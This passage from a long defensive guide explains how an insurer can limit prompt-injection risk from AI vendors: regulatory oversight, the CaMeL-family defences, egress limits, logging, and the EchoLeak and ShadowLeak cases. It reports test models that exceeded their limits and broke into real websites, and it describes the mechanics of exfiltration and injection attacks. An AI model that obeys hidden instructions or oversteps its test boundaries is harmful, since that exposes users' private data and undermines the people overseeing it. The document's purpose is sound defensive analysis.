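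A supplier that obstructs this work faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €100,000 a day and about €18 million in total, or 0.5% of its annual turnover. The penalty can force a supplier to admit inspectors or report what it has done, but it doesn't apply to a supplier that openly declines to follow a recommendation. Supervisors can publicise such a refusal and, as a last resort, order financial companies to suspend or stop using the service, which would leave the insurer needing a replacement.

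The Lead Overseer's process for making recommendations is slow compared with the pace of new models. Before making a recommendation, the Lead Overseer must give the supplier 30 days to show how the recommendation would affect customers outside finance. The supplier then has 60 days to accept it or explain its refusal. By comparison, OpenAI published system cards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 less than six weeks apart. Recommendations on access controls or subcontracting would stay relevant much longer than findings about one model's weaknesses.

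EU regulators also have limited reach abroad. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months, but inspectors can visit its premises abroad only if the supplier consents and the host country does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies. The authorities also have few staff for this work, about 30 supervisors from 2026 according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, though they work in joint teams with national authorities.

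In Britain, the Treasury designates suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee them. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, these regulators can gather information, assess a supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. They oversee only the systemic services a supplier provides to the financial sector.

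Authorities designate suppliers for their importance to the financial system, not for the quality of their security, so designation doesn't certify that a supplier is secure. The UK government states that financial companies remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers. The supervisors send their findings to other authorities, so an EU insurer would normally learn of a risk through its own national supervisor.

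### Who had been designated by late 2026

EU authorities designated their first 19 critical third-party providers (CTPPs) in November 2025, listed in ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025). The UK designated its first four in July 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the UK designated five more on November 17, for a total of nine.

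| Jurisdiction | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| EU, November 2025 | Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, Google Cloud, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, Microsoft, NTT DATA, Oracle, Orange, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services |
| UK, July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| UK, November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

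No specialist AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is on either list. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which are listed, develop language models, and some also sell other developers' models through their clouds. An insurer that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud is buying from a designated supplier, but a supervisor has not necessarily examined how the model handles hostile email. The EU's list names companies without specifying services, and the British announcement in July concerned cloud services and didn't mention AI.

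Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2 expected specialist AI developers to qualify for direct supervision in future. The Act lets suppliers apply voluntarily, and Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee had already recommended designating AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* suggests that a developer recommended in December 2026 would not be designated until about June 2027.

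Supervisors may reach some developers sooner through those developers' customers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) points out that supervisors can examine how a designated company manages its subcontractors. If that company builds a product on another developer's model, supervisors could ask the company how it checked the developer, though they would be relying on the company's answers.

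### When the testers fail

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), one company, Irregular, ran the test environments in all three cases. Irregular had raised $80 million the previous year, and all three developers were its clients.

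OpenAI (2026) gives the clearest account of its own case. Irregular asked OpenAI's models to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated company, and told them they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the internet, and the fictional company had the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently through a basic weakness, and used credentials it found there. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 and paused the tests. OpenAI treats this as separate from its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which became public at about the same time.

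Accounts differ on why the test environment had internet access. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the access was meant to make the tests realistic, whereas OpenAI says the environment was meant to be isolated. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stresses that no model had escaped through a sophisticated attack. That is somewhat reassuring about the models, but not about the tester, whose job included keeping the environment closed.

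The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, had similar trouble in the same month. In a test that began on July 25, it deliberately gave models internet access but didn't clearly tell them how they could use it. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

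These tests measured how well models attack, with some safeguards deliberately lowered, so they aren't evidence that the models follow hidden instructions in email. But they show that three vendors can choose the same outside tester and be affected by the same mistake. The insurer also depends on a single source when it compares products, because its only directly comparable figures for Claude and Gemini came from Gray Swan's benchmark. A flaw in that benchmark could distort the figures for both. A buyer should ask who ran each test, who checked the test environment and whether anything went wrong.

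### How far inspection rights should go

Supporters of wider inspection rights can point out that customers now take a lot on trust. The vendor picks its auditor and writes the list of controls, and a small customer has little power to demand more. Anyone with access to the servers could quickly answer some questions, such as how the vendor encodes role tags. A public inspector could also discover that many financial companies depend on one model through different products, a shared dependence that no single customer can see.

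Vendors object that inspections put other customers' data at risk. A vendor with 1,000 customers like the insurer handles 10 million emails a day, and an inspector who watched live traffic would see 999 of other customers' emails for each one of the insurer's. If every customer had the same right, the insurer's emails would be open to auditors from 999 other companies. Attackers can also steal the accounts inspectors need and the notes they keep.

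Repeated audits also burden both vendors and their customers, since engineers who are answering auditors have less time to fix weaknesses. According to the EU law, separate inspections by many authorities would create "redundancy, burden and complexity" for suppliers without giving supervisors a complete picture. Large vendors can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so inspection duties could leave customers with fewer vendors to choose from.

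Most of these objections apply much more strongly to giving every customer unlimited access than to one good inspection on behalf of many customers. An inspector can learn a great deal from the code, the settings and a test account filled with invented emails, without reading any real ones. Some questions, such as whether old prompts are still stored, require real records, but the inspector can search those records for a customer's own canary tokens and report only whether they were found.

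A shortage of competent inspectors may be harder to solve. The EU's roughly 30 supervisors already have 19 large suppliers to oversee, and the incidents at Irregular and the AI Security Institute show that even specialists are still learning to test these models safely. For now, the insurer's best chance of examining its vendor more closely is probably to join other customers in a shared audit. It should ask for the auditor's detailed test results, because a certificate alone would leave the same questions unanswered as the SOC 2 report.

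## Limiting the harm a misled model can do

The insurer may never find out how its vendor handles hidden instructions, but it can limit the damage if one succeeds. It can restrict what the assistant may read, what it may do and where its output can go, mostly without seeing inside the service. It should set these limits on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow whatever instructions a stranger's email contains.

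### Private data, untrusted input and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker's instruction reaches the model through the untrusted content, the model uses its access to fetch private data, and the outside connection lets it send that data to the attacker. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) finds the same combination in the Copilot flaw mentioned earlier.

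The ways a misled model can leak data are not always obvious. For example, it can put a stolen password in a web address, and the password reaches the attacker's server when someone clicks the link or a program loads an image from that address.

Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted input the attacker can't reach the model, and without a way to send data out the model can't deliver what it collects. An assistant that reads strangers' email has to accept untrusted input, so the insurer must remove one of the other two. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest to remove. Willison is not satisfied with filters advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying.

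A misled assistant that has no way to send data out cannot steal it, but it can still delete a file, close an alert or let a malicious email through.

### Narrow permissions

The simplest limit is to give the assistant's account only the access its task requires. A tool that can send any text to any address is far more dangerous than one that can only send a standard acknowledgement to an email's sender. In the safer version, ordinary software fills in the recipient and the text, so the model decides only whether to send the message.

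Limiting how much the model can retrieve also helps. Suppose the software behind the insurer's search tool allows five searches per email and returns at most ten messages per search. One successful attack then exposes at most 50 of the 40,000 stored messages, and an attacker who wants them all needs at least 800 successes. At an attack success rate of 0.5%, that would take about 160,000 emails, which the insurer would surely notice. But a text that works 60% of the time, like the one in the insurer's tests, would need only about 1,300 emails, and an attacker who searches for "bank details" may get what they want from the first 50 messages. The limit gives staff time to notice an attack, but removing the search tool protects the messages much better.

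### Separating reading from acting

Some tasks require both reading untrusted text and using a powerful tool. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing such tasks between two models. A planning model receives only trusted instructions and chooses the actions, while a reading model processes the untrusted text and has no tools.

Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the insurer wants its assistant to answer questions about the status of a claim. CaMeL would handle an email in four steps:

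1. The planning model receives the staff's instruction and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that extracts the claim number, looks up the claim and sends its status to the person who asked.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It gives the email to the reading model, which returns a claim number.
3. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
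4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against the insurer's rules and allows or refuses the action.

If the email contains an instruction to search for passwords, the planning model never receives it, so the program contains no such search. But the stranger can still supply another customer's claim number, and the program will look up that claim. The interpreter then needs the records to prevent disclosure. They show that the sender may not read this claim's status, so the interpreter does not send it.

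A fixed output format limits the reading model further. If the interpreter accepts only a ten-digit number, the reading model can return a wrong number but not a paragraph of new instructions. Free text is riskier because another model may read it later.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agents that fetched and summarised the data kept to their plans, but the summary passed the instruction on to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the summary as part of its user's request and sent the email as well.

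The insurer could have the same problem when the AI feature in its ticket software summarises a ticket based on a stranger's email, so it should find out whether that feature treats ticket text as untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues solve the problem in their system, multi-CaMeL, by sending instructions and data between agents separately and keeping the records of where the data came from.

Checks can also happen before the program starts. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate the planning model's program into a map of every path it could take, then test the map against rules. One of their examples is that a security team's assistant may not disconnect a computer from the network without approval:

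Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation)).

CaMeLoT detects a missing approval before any tool runs and can prompt the planning model to correct the program. CaMeL alone would detect it only when the program reached the step that needed approval, perhaps after a long incident-response investigation.

### How well these designs work

The table compares tests of CaMeL and its successors. The original result comes from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). AgentDojo is the set of simulated office tasks that the US government's testers also used, and MultiAgentDojo divides its tasks among several agents. AssetOpsBench contains maintenance tasks for industrial equipment.

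| Test | Attack success rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, original CaMeL | No successes among the kinds of attack CaMeL covers | 77% of tasks completed, against 84% without it |
| MultiAgentDojo, average of five models | 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it in each agent, 0.0% with multi-CaMeL | On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL in each agent cost 21.6 percentage points and multi-CaMeL another 3.2 |
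| AgentDyn, using GPT-4o | 37.8% without CaMeL, 0% with it | 53% of tasks completed without CaMeL or an attack, 0% with it |

The last row comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Its 60 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information and to follow some harmless instructions from outsiders, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL, which fixes its plan at the start, completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, so AgentDojo makes a rigid design look more useful than it would be for open-ended work.

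The insurer's email sorting follows the same steps every time, so the AgentDojo result is probably the better guide. AgentDyn would be the better guide for an assistant that arranges repairs with garages it has never dealt with.

The loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by 13.4 percentage points. CaMeL also takes more computing. In the original test it used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simpler defences.

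The near-zero attack rates should be read with caution because the benchmarks use fixed attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of those in MultiAgentDojo even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't measure any benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without rules about who may receive which data, so their results show protection against added actions, but not against a stranger who supplies someone else's claim number.

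*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning those rules on halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It also found gaps in CaMeL's data tracking. For example, a program can reveal that an account balance is high by skipping a step it would otherwise take, and CaMeL doesn't record that the result depends on the balance. The paper's own agent, whose tracking rests on computer-checked proofs, resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs with its checks always on. It was about as useful as CaMeL without the rules.

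Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before each action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. This design retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models when it had five attempts at each task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one attempt at each of the same tasks, it succeeded 28% of the time. Attackers couldn't add actions to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could make the agent choose the wrong prepared action.

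Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions and can be added to an existing agent without changing it. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools for agents, tested it on a small model. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%. An attack written specifically to deceive Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though a more skilled attacker might have got past it.

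An adapted defense can also lose its protection. *INFUSE* (2026) applied Progent and a simplified form of CaMeL to agents that run commands on a computer, and found no clear reduction in attacks. Progent also reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results apply to the adapted versions, not the original systems. A vendor's "CaMeL-style" product is also an adaptation, so a buyer has reason to test it before relying on the figures published for CaMeL.

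### Blocking outgoing connections

A customer can allow its assistant to contact only a short list of addresses. Ordinary software enforces the list, so no hidden instruction can talk it into an exception. But the list itself may be too generous, as Willison records in several products:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own service. Researchers showed that a hidden instruction could upload a user's files there with the attacker's key, and the attacker could then download them.
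- Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a public website on which anyone can create a page that records incoming requests.
- Salesforce allowed images from an address it no longer owned. Researchers registered the address and received customers' data.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside, so opening one could send data to an attacker.

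The insurer should therefore ask who can receive data at each permitted address, and whether its mail and ticket programs load images automatically. If the insurer has to permit outgoing email, blocking websites won't be enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a hidden instruction can then get the model to put sensitive data in a plausible message.

Some outgoing connections start on the vendor's computers, where the customer's firewall can't block them, so only the vendor can restrict them. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the requests ChatGPT can send to other sites. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers, but the setting makes it harder for attackers to use them to send out stolen data.

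### Which limits need the vendor's help

A customer that builds its own application on a vendor's model can use most of these designs without the vendor's cooperation. CaMeL, for example, adds protections outside the model and does not need access to its internals. A customer that buys a finished product has fewer choices.

| Design | Application built on a bare model | Finished product |
|---|---|---|
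| Narrow permissions | The customer sets them | The customer can restrict accounts and tokens, but needs the vendor's settings to turn off individual tools |
| Separate reading model | The customer can build it | Only the vendor can add it |
| Fixed output format | The customer's software rejects anything else | The vendor must offer it, unless the output passes through the customer's software |
| Tracking of data | The customer can build it, with considerable work | Only the vendor can add it |
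| Blocked connections | The customer blocks its own, but needs the vendor for tools the vendor runs | Mostly the vendor |
| Human approval | The customer's software can require it | The vendor must offer it, unless the action takes place in the customer's own system |

### When people have to approve

Human approval seems to suit actions that are rare and hard to undo. People who approve many requests stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding tool accept 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

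Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a model to review each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published this study to justify replacing most approvals with that check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Willison accepts that the check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

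Approving one action for each of the insurer's 10,000 daily emails would take about 83 hours of work a day at 30 seconds per approval, so the insurer should ask for approval only a few times a day, for actions such as sending a customer's file outside the company. The request should show the actual recipient and file, because a misled model could write a reassuring summary. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests.

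### Three sets of permissions for the insurer

Suppose the vendor offers the insurer a new tool that lets the assistant send email. The insurer compares this broad version with two narrower ones.

| | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| May read | The new email and all 40,000 stored messages | The new email and up to ten earlier messages on the same claim | The new email only |
| May do | Search and send email | Write a ticket | Return one of four labels |
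| Output can reach | Any address | The insurer's staff and ticket software | A program that sorts email |
| Worst exposure | All 40,000 messages | Ten messages per email, if the ticket system has a way out | Almost nothing |
| Remaining harm | Fraudulent emails from the insurer's own address | False statements in tickets | Wrong labels |

The broad version combines all three dangerous abilities, so one hidden instruction could make the model start sending stored messages to an attacker. Without a limit on the number of searches, the attacker could eventually obtain them all.

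In the middle version, ordinary software chooses the ten earlier messages after checking that the sender's address belongs to the claim. The ticket system must show plain text, without images or links. A misled assistant could still write that staff have already verified a claimant's new bank details. CaMeL doesn't prevent this either, because it controls the assistant's actions, not whether its summaries are true. Staff should check bank details in the original records.

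The narrow version handles each email in a new conversation and returns "malicious", "suspicious", "harmless" or "cannot tell". The sorting program treats any other answer as "cannot tell" and sends the email to a clerk. Besides the email, the only private text the model sees is the staff's instructions, and one of four labels can reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about them. An attacker would also need a way to learn which label the model chose, such as an automatic reply that differs by label.

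That protection would weaken if somebody later gave the model access to a customer's record. A ten-digit policy number contains about 33 bits, so an attacker who could see the labels would need at least 17 emails to extract it. Keeping private data away from the model prevents such a leak, which fixed labels only slow down.

The model can still choose the wrong label. The assistant normally detects 19 malicious emails each day. If all of them contained hidden text that worked 3% of the time, about one more would get past the assistant every two days, though the ordinary mail filter would still examine it.

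A useful assistant has to let a stranger's email affect what it does. To assess the risk that remains, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the assistant with an imaginary one that has the same plan and permissions but never obeys untrusted text. If the imaginary assistant would also leak something, a better model won't prevent that leak, so the customer has to change the plan or the permissions. The broad version might fail this test without any hidden instruction, for example if staff told it to send the whole claim file to anyone who quoted a claim number.

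### What the insurer gives up

The narrow version of the assistant no longer looks up background for the clerks. If they spend two minutes looking it up for each of the 119 emails the assistant flags in a day, they will do about four more hours of work. Ordinary software can save much of this time by showing a clerk the sender's earlier messages beside the new one, without passing them to the model.

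Other tasks are harder to recover, such as adding a meeting to a calendar because an email requests one, since the assistant has to act on a stranger's words. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest open problem for these designs, because the usual answer is to ask the user for approval, which brings back the problem of approvals that nobody reads. The insurer could let the assistant add a provisional meeting, which staff can easily delete, but not let it accept a change to a customer's bank account. The narrow version seems the best choice for most of the insurer's email, with the middle version available for claims whose senders the insurer has verified.

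### When the vendor changes the settings

Permissions in a vendor's product may change without the customer changing them. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making automatic checks, instead of requests to the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Customers who had set their own default in Claude Code kept it, while those who had relied on the old default got the new one. Administrators could turn the automatic mode off.

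The insurer should therefore choose each important setting explicitly, even when the default is what it wants. Where possible, it should also enforce the limit in its own systems. If the assistant's token can't open the 40,000 stored messages, a new search button in the vendor's product won't give it access to them. After each update, staff can have the assistant try a forbidden search and confirm that the insurer's mail server blocks it.

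## Keeping records and responding to a flaw at the vendor

When the insurer's mail server blocks a forbidden search, it also records the attempt. The log entry may be the first sign of an attack, and one of the few pieces of evidence the insurer holds itself. Suppose the vendor announces in June that hidden instructions have been able to mislead its assistant since January. The assistant has read about 1.5 million of the insurer's emails since then, and the insurer has to find out whether any of them contained such an attack, using only records that somebody was already keeping in January.

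### Seven records

An investigator needs to know the model's inputs, actions and outputs, and who approved the result. A customer that builds its own application can record much of this by running a gateway, a program that passes all requests to the vendor and returns all responses.

| Record | What a vendor may supply | What the customer's gateway can capture | What nobody outside the vendor holds |
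|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A name in the answer or audit log | The same name, with the time | Changes the vendor made without changing the name |
| Full input | Prompts, sometimes through a separate tool | Everything the customer's application sent | Hidden instructions and the exact tokens |
| Retrieved documents | Names of files and emails | The text that the customer's own search returned | Text that the vendor's search added |
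| Tool calls | A list of some actions | Every call to the customer's own tools, with the result | Full details of calls to tools on the vendor's computers |
| Filter decisions | A yes-or-no field | Refusals, errors and empty answers | Scores, thresholds and near misses |
| Output | Answers, sometimes through a separate tool | The answer as it arrived | Drafts that a filter removed |
| Approvals | Varies by product | Who approved, when, and what the request showed | Approvals inside the vendor's product, unless it exports them |

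The gateway column applies only when the customer's own software sends the requests. Staff who use Copilot in Outlook connect directly to Microsoft, so their employer depends on Microsoft's records. Microsoft creates these automatically for any organisation that has auditing turned on. For other companies' AI applications, Microsoft charges for the records by use and keeps them for 180 days.

Each request also needs a number that appears in every record about it. The insurer receives an email about every nine seconds on average, and more often during office hours, so the assistant may be working on several at once. Without this number, an investigator who finds a suspicious search at 9:14 may not be able to tell which email caused it. The insurer should also save each version of its own instructions and settings, because staff may have changed them since the attack.

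Tool calls are often the most informative record. If an email about a broken window led the assistant to search for "bank details", the insurer has good reason to suspect a hidden instruction, even if nobody has found one. The mail server's log is better evidence of that search than the assistant's summary, because the assistant can't edit the log.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list misconfigured logging as a weakness of deployed systems and delayed detection as a risk. They also consider incident response for language-model systems an open research problem, so a customer can't expect to find a well-tested procedure to copy.

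### Keeping evidence without keeping too much

Complete records would help an investigator, but they would also expose sensitive content if stolen. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that putting sensitive content in a general audit log would be a major privacy violation, because every administrator could read it. An attacker who took over one administrator's account could then collect large amounts of company data from the log alone. The insurer would also undermine its request for zero data retention by the vendor if it kept every email in a poorly protected log of its own.

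How long customers should keep records depends on how late news of a flaw might arrive. The last two columns of this table use the delays in the Medicare breach and EchoLeak, both described below.

| Insurer keeps full text for | Emails a thief could take | If news arrives after 83 days | If news arrives after five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300,000 | The text is gone | The text is gone |
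| 90 days | 900,000 | The insurer has a week left to save it | The text is gone |
| 180 days | 1.8 million | The insurer has 97 days left | The insurer has about a month left |

The insurer could keep different records for different periods. It could keep times, versions, document names and tool calls for a year or more, since these reveal much less than the emails. It could keep the full text for 30 days, or for 180 days when the assistant used a tool, refused or returned an empty answer. The longer period wouldn't cover an attack that only changed a label, which is the main danger once the assistant has no tools, so the insurer might also keep the full text of a random sample of the other emails for longer than 30 days.

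If the insurer already archives its incoming email, the gateway doesn't need a second copy. It can store the message's number and a hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing the text changes the hash, so the insurer can later show that the archived email is the one the model read. But a hash can't restore an email that has been deleted from the archive. Saving only the visible text would be a mistake because it could discard an attack hidden in white type.

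Full text belongs in a separate encrypted store that records who opens it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list log abuse among the things an insider can do, and requiring two people to approve access would make that harder.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

A vendor's log may be incomplete, even if the customer keeps it for years. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, was testing a product that used the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot. He found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened the file, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. A user could cause this deliberately by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way and left no record of which ones.

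*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes the gap slightly more narrowly, as details missing from the records of Copilot's use of files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document storage service. Either way, an investigator who searched the log for a particular file would not have found every time Copilot opened it.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which told him a full fix would be in place on August 17. On a call on August 14, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

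Nobody has published a count of the missing records. Korman came across the gap by accident, so it probably affected some users who weren't trying to hide anything. The fix corrected later records, and a customer can test that by repeating Korman's request and checking the log. Gaps from before August 18, 2025 are harder to find, so a file's absence from the log in that period is poor evidence that nobody read it through Copilot.

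### ShadowLeak and the customer's network

A company that distrusts the vendor's log might hope to see stolen data leaving through its own network. The security company Radware found a flaw, ShadowLeak, in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches a user's connected accounts and the web to write a report. A single email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research send personal data from the user's Gmail account to an attacker's server.

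The data would have travelled straight from OpenAI's computers to the attacker. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a company's web gateway, browser rules and software for monitoring its computers could not have detected or stopped this. The user would have seen nothing unusual either, because the attack did not need to display anything. OpenAI's safeguards blocked Radware's first attempts, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests.

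Radware reported the flaw through the reporting service Bugcrowd on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on September 3, 77 days after the report. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Radware, which sells products for protecting AI agents, demonstrated the attack itself, so its report is evidence that the theft was possible, but not that criminals carried it out.

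A customer could still have found some clues in the systems the assistant connected to. The insurer's mail server, for example, records which stored messages the assistant opens. If the assistant had opened an employee's personnel file while answering a question about a car claim, the insurer would have had reason to investigate, but the log couldn't have shown where the contents went next. A canary token among the stored messages might have raised an alarm, but only if the thief used it.

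### EchoLeak from report to publication

Researchers at Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and it became public in June. No attacker is known to have used it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the attacker only had to send the user one email. The email evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email while answering the user, the model followed its hidden instructions and put private data into a web address in the answer. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but it missed links written in a certain form. The address was for an image, so the user's program tried to load it automatically, without the user clicking anything. A security policy limited where images could come from,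 but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that could pass the request on to an outside server.

Customers had nothing to install in May. In June they had several ways to look for past attacks, but none were conclusive. They could search their mailboxes for strange messages from outsiders. They could also search the audit log for cases where Copilot had opened both an outsider's email and a confidential file to produce an answer. But Copilot also does this in plenty of legitimate work, and some file names could have been missing from the log until August.

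Two other records would have been much less useful than they appear. The log's injection field could easily have contained "no", because the attack was designed to evade Microsoft's detector. A network log would probably show the user's computer connecting to Microsoft Teams, as it does all day in many offices. The request that carried the data to the attacker would have come from Microsoft's servers.

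Customers also couldn't test whether the attack had worked on them in March. If they sent a suspicious old email to Copilot again in June, it would fail because the service had been repaired, which would show only that this email no longer worked. For the period before May, they had to rely on Microsoft's search of its own records.

An investigator looking for guidance on EchoLeak should search for its catalogue number, CVE-2025-32711, because some articles confuse it with SearchLeak, a separate flaw from 2026 with a similar name. Customers cannot treat evidence that a vendor repaired one flaw as evidence that it repaired the other.

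### When vendors announce a repair

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists EchoLeak. Security teams and their software use CVE numbers to track flaws, so they can easily miss a flaw that has no number. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though customers had nothing to install, but it didn't give one to the audit-log gap.

Microsoft's first reason was that it assigns numbers when customers have to act to protect themselves. Korman replied that this contradicted Microsoft's written policy. Microsoft then said it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this reason fits the policy, but thinks the policy is wrong. A severity rating mainly reflects how much harm an attacker could do, so it may be a poor guide to whether customers need to recheck old records.

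| Flaw | Vendor's repair | What the vendor made known |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | May 2025 | A public CVE number in June |
| Audit-log gap, Microsoft | August 2025 | No CVE number and no planned notice to customers |
| ShadowLeak, OpenAI | Early August 2025 | Acknowledgement to the researchers in September |
| Misdirected answers in Vertex AI, Google | After discovery in September 2025 | A public security bulletin |

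Four cases are far too few to rank the companies, and the two Microsoft cases show that one vendor can treat similar fixes differently. In two of the four cases, customers depended on outside researchers to publish the details.

Vendors have good reasons to repair flaws quietly. Customers don't have to do anything, and a detailed announcement could help attackers target other products. Radware points out that the method behind ShadowLeak could work through any connected source of text, including shared documents, calendar invitations and chat messages. Also, a vendor that fixed 20 small weaknesses a week and announced each one would send more than 1,000 notices a year, and customers would soon stop reading them.

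But a repair only protects customers from that day on. A company may have cleared an employee of copying files because the log had no record of it, or given the log to a court. Korman adds that some organisations rely on Microsoft's log to comply with American health-privacy law. Customers can't correct those decisions if nobody tells them the log was incomplete.

Secrecy is also harder to justify for a hosted service than for software that customers install. When a company publishes a flaw in installed software, attackers can use it against everyone who hasn't updated yet. A complete server-side fix leaves no old copies to attack. The vendor may need time to warn other companies with similar products, which justifies delaying publication by a few weeks but not keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

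A reasonable rule would be for the vendor to notify customers whenever a flaw could have exposed their data or made their records wrong, and to report minor repairs in a monthly summary. The notice should give the first and last dates of the exposure and the products and settings affected. It should also describe what traces an attack would have left in the customer's logs and say how far back the vendor searched its own logs.

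These details can save a customer a lot of work. Suppose a flaw was open for 100 days, during which the insurer received a million emails. If the vendor discloses only that "a crafted email could expose data", the insurer would need 50,000 hours to check them all at three minutes each. If the vendor adds that the attack made the assistant search stored messages and then write a web address in a ticket, the insurer can check just the tickets that contain outside addresses. If there are 500, that would take 25 hours. The vendor doesn't have to include the malicious text itself.

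### The Medicare portal

Notice came late after a breach in Australia. The agent that caused the breach was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, was not using the agent as a customer.

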